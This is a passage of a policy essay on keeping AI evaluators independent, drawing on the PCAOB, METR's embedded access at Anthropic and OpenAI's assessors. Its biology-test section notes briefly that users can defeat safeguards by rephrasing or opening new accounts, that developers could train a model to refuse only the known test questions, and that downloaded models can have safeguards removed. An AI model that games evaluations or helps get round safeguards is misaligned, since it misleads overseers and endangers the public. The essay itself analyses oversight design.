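The law also requires members to serve full-time and hold no other job. They can't share in an accounting firm's profits or take payments from one, apart from fixed payments such as a retired partner's pension. An accountant who chairs the board can't have practised in the five years before her appointment. South Africa's audit regulator has the same 40% limit, but applies it to people who are still registered auditors.

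A pension is a weaker tie than a salary, since it doesn't rise with the firm's profits, but a retired partner still depends on her old firm's survival. Friendships and habits of mind remain too. Demetrios Logothetis, who became chairman in 2026, spent 40 years at Ernst & Young before retiring in 2019 (SEC, 2026). He easily meets the five-year rule, but his time away can hardly have undone a 40-year habit of seeing audits from the firm's side.

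The board's worst known breach of independence involved its staff. Between 2015 and 2017, former PCAOB employees who had moved to KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. A PCAOB employee who leaked some of this information was looking for a job at KPMG. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that included its use of the lists. The limits on board members' backgrounds and payments could not have prevented this, because the leaks came from staff who hoped to work for the industry.

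In 2026 the board is weaker than it was. The SEC (2026) cut the board's budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million, the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' pay by 42%. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* notes that enforcement actions fell in 2025. In June, Logothetis, the chair, set out plans to change both the inspections and a new standard on firms' quality control (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the board would soon close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

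Enforcement had already declined before the former Ernst & Young partner became chair, so his appointment doesn't explain that decline. The SEC appoints all five board members and approves the board's budget, and the SEC's chairman has said that oversight of auditors should not impose "excessive burdens on businesses". Limiting the board to two accountants stops the profession from outvoting everyone else, but it can't do much if the agency that picks the other three members also wants lighter regulation.

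The board's funding is a better feature to copy. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, so the audit firms it inspects can't threaten to stop paying. An AI equivalent would need another source, since the developers are the companies under audit.

### Assessors inside the company

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time, which makes their work less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that is.

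On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement with the outside evaluator METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The six evaluators can therefore learn things that nobody would think to write in a formal reply.

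Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the missing text. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. It withholds the design partly because the evaluators may also work for its rivals.

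OpenAI made agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that each would work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but that OpenAI could redact confidential information and ask for delays. Having several assessors should make OpenAI less dependent on one organisation's judgement, provided that some of their scopes overlap. But more assessors can also mean more ties to industry. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, in a 2025 funding round, so a rival of OpenAI has a stake in one of its assessors.

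METR's assessment of the speed of progress at Anthropic, published in November, shows that close access can reveal a lot, though little of it may reach the public. METR did this work under an older agreement, separate from the October terms. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers examined staff surveys, test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, and interviewed about 15 key employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

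METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on missing evidence. In its statement on the redactions, METR accepts that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal on questions this important.

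ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He wrote that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. The second reason is serious. But readers who can't check the evidence have to decide whether to trust the assessor, so the assessor's own ties matter more than they would in an ordinary published study.

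### Whether access creates ties

METR has been unusually open about its ties to AI companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. But until a company approved the release of its information, it could have left the project without METR telling the public.

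METR wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this affected its decisions. It offered them the silent exit, set a high bar for contesting their redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between them. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

Each of these choices is defensible, and a careful evaluator should leave out claims it can't support. But outsiders can't tell how many claims METR left out, or how many doubtful cases were decided in the companies' favor. Pooled funding would not solve this problem, because METR, by its own account, already refuses the companies' money and even donations from frontier developers' employees.

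METR has criticized Anthropic on large questions even though it could lose its access. In October 2025 METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage risks were justified on balance. But the following May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about catastrophic risk from automated research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the report. In November it found that the company's August report had understated the acceleration. METR would not have published the last two findings if keeping its access were its overriding concern.

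METR made these findings before its six employees had spent much time inside Anthropic, so they provide little evidence about the effects of sharing an office for a year. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for a government that has a legal right to send them. Anthropic invited METR and wrote the criteria for a suitable evaluator, which include expertise and having no shares in the company. Fathom notes that OpenAI's policy blueprint from the same year would also have had developers hire their own auditors.

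Large banks also get more examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, whereas banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff.

METR would find rotation difficult because it lists only 27 technical staff. If it replaced the whole team of six every year and never sent anyone back, it would run out of people in four and a half years, or in a little over two if it also kept a team of six at OpenAI. Assessors who moved between rivals would also alarm the companies, which might show them less.

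Secrecy makes the team harder to supervise. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. METR (2026) explains that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and that only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a code name. These rules are necessary to protect the companies' secrets, but they leave few colleagues who could notice if the team became too sympathetic to its hosts. A government supervisor who could read the unredacted reports would reduce this problem, and Illinois's SB 315 would let the Attorney General read them.

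### Hiring people who have left

A certification body can also hire people who used to work for AI companies. A former safeguards engineer knows which internal documents to ask for and which reassuring answers to doubt, and she can run tests without the company's help. Evaluators already hire this way. METR's founder came from OpenAI, and METR hired another researcher from there, according to a progress report (METR, 2025).

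A former employee of an AI company who works for a certification body has the familiar conflicts over shares, friendships and her own past work, and she might also judge the company too harshly if she left in anger. Her confidentiality agreement is easier to overlook. She can use her general skill, but she may not be free to tell the body about a particular weakness she saw at the company, even if the body needs to know about it.

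Nobody seems to have measured whether AI evaluators go easy on their former employers. The nearest evidence is probably Li's study of grant reviewers. Those reviewers did not hold shares in the applicants, so the certification body should at least make former employees sell their shares in the companies they left. Such shares have been difficult to sell, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported in early November that Anthropic planned to list its shares on the stock market, which would eventually make selling them much easier.

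A cooling-off period weakens friendships and gives the body time to check for conflicts, but it also wastes knowledge. Suppose, using invented figures, that 12 people who have run safeguards against biological misuse leave AI companies each year, and that their knowledge stays useful for three years. At any time, 36 former employees would have useful knowledge. A one-year wait would leave 24 of them eligible, a two-year wait 12, and a three-year wait none. The wait also excludes the people whose knowledge is most recent. The real numbers would be smaller, because many people who leave one developer go straight to another.

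The PCAOB's five-year rule for its chair would work poorly in AI. Anyone who qualified in December 2026 would have left the industry by December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

A ban that covers only the former employer excludes much less expertise. If there are five developers, someone who has just left one could assess the other four immediately. California's 12-month bar is narrower still. But this kind of rule doesn't help when the body is writing a test that all five developers must pass, because the test always affects her former employer. The body could let her advise on the test but keep her out of the decision.

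### Answering objections in public

A certification body can also publish its draft requirements, invite comments and explain in writing why it accepted or rejected each serious objection. American federal agencies do this for most rules, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. California's working groups are a weaker version, because the agency has to report what the groups found but doesn't have to answer every objection.

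The American Chemistry Council asked IARC for something similar. It wanted draft evaluations opened to public comment and independent peer review, with IARC's director responsible for ensuring that the final text responded fully. IARC didn't agree, though it did publish the comments it received on its own rules in 2018, including a critic's call for a "top-to-bottom, comprehensive review" of those rules (IARC, 2018).

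Unlike private meetings, public answers put companies' claims on the record. If a developer says that a limit on wrong answers is impossible to meet and a rival meets it a year later, everyone can see that the first company was mistaken or exaggerating. Rivals can also contradict one another before the body decides. Unequal resources remain a problem, since a large developer can pay ten people to write comments and a patients' group may have one volunteer.

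The questions a certification body asks affect what it learns. In April 2026 the PCAOB asked the public about its priorities for the next few years. According to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, the PCAOB also planned a separate consultation on its quality control standard for audit firms, which it had adopted but not yet put into force. It was expected to ask which requirements might be unnecessary. Audit firms will have plenty to say about that, but investors probably won't, because they rarely read such standards. A fairer consultation would also ask which requirements are too weak.

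A body that must answer objections may still answer them badly. If it has little technical knowledge, it may write a long reply rejecting a sound objection, or accept a weak one because it can't think of a reply. Consultation therefore works best for a body that already has some expert staff.

### A test for misuse in biology

Suppose a certification body has seven members, none of whom works for an AI company: two virologists, a public health official, a statistician, a university computer scientist, a lawyer and a patients' representative. They have to design a test of whether a chatbot would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. In their first draft, they ask the chatbot 200 dangerous questions, once each, and pass it if it answers no more than two.

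A chatbot whose safeguards fail on 1% of dangerous requests would pass this test about two times in three. But a person who wants the answer can keep rephrasing the question. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 50 attempts give a chance of about 40%. If the company closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance falls to about 5% per account, but someone who can open ten accounts still has a chance of about 40%.

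The statistician could do these sums. She doesn't know how often people rephrase blocked requests, when each company closes accounts, or how many of the people it bans come back. The five arrangements would help her to different degrees:

| Arrangement | What it would add | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Observers from developers | A warning, while the members are still drafting, that safeguards act on accounts as well as on single answers | Awkward facts that nobody asks about, such as how easily banned users return |
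| Two seats for former practitioners | Members who know to ask about returning users and who stay for the vote | Current practice, if they left some years ago, and every company's actual figures |
| Embedded evaluators | Real figures on repeated attempts and closed accounts | Developers that refuse access, and perhaps the conversations themselves |
| Former employees as assessors | Testers who know how people get round safeguards | Secrets that they promised their old employers to keep |
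| Public comments with answers | Objections from people whom nobody thought to invite, such as vaccine researchers whose work the safeguards block | Whatever the companies prefer not to put in writing |

Biology makes some of these arrangements harder to use. IARC's observers can listen to the whole scientific discussion, but a developer that learned the 200 questions could train its chatbot to refuse exactly those. Publishing the questions for comment would let developers do the same and might help someone who wanted to cause harm. The members would have to discuss the method in the open and choose the questions in private. They could let former practitioners see the questions if those people could not go back to a developer until the body had replaced the questions.

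Embedded evaluators could supply the missing figures, which are the biggest gap, but Anthropic does not share customer data with METR, and that includes chatbot conversations. The company would have to calculate the figures itself, and the evaluators could check its method but not the underlying conversations. The evaluators with the most relevant expertise also have the weakest rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has the lowest of three tiers of access, so it needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

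The body could get round this by making full reports to its seven members a condition of the certificate, even if the public version had gaps. To specify what the reports must contain, it could use *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). The standard covers what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the results affected the company's decisions. Its contributors include people from METR and SecureBio. OpenAI has already invited outside teams to assess whether GPT-5 could help plan laboratory work, so developers can arrange such tests when they want to.

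Public comments might expose a flaw in the draft that the large chatbot companies have no reason to mention. Some developers release models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. These users have no account to close, and skilled ones can often remove the safeguards, so the certifier would have to test the model with its safeguards removed. A university group that works with these models would probably point this out.

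Two former practitioners would hold 2/7 of the votes, close to the weighting model's best weight for a moderately biased expert. They would be most useful when the members set the pass mark, because they could tell whether a developer is right that a stricter mark is impossible. But whether a 5% chance per account is low enough depends on how many people might try, how many could use the answer and how much harm they could do. The virologists and the public health official are better placed than any developer to estimate that.
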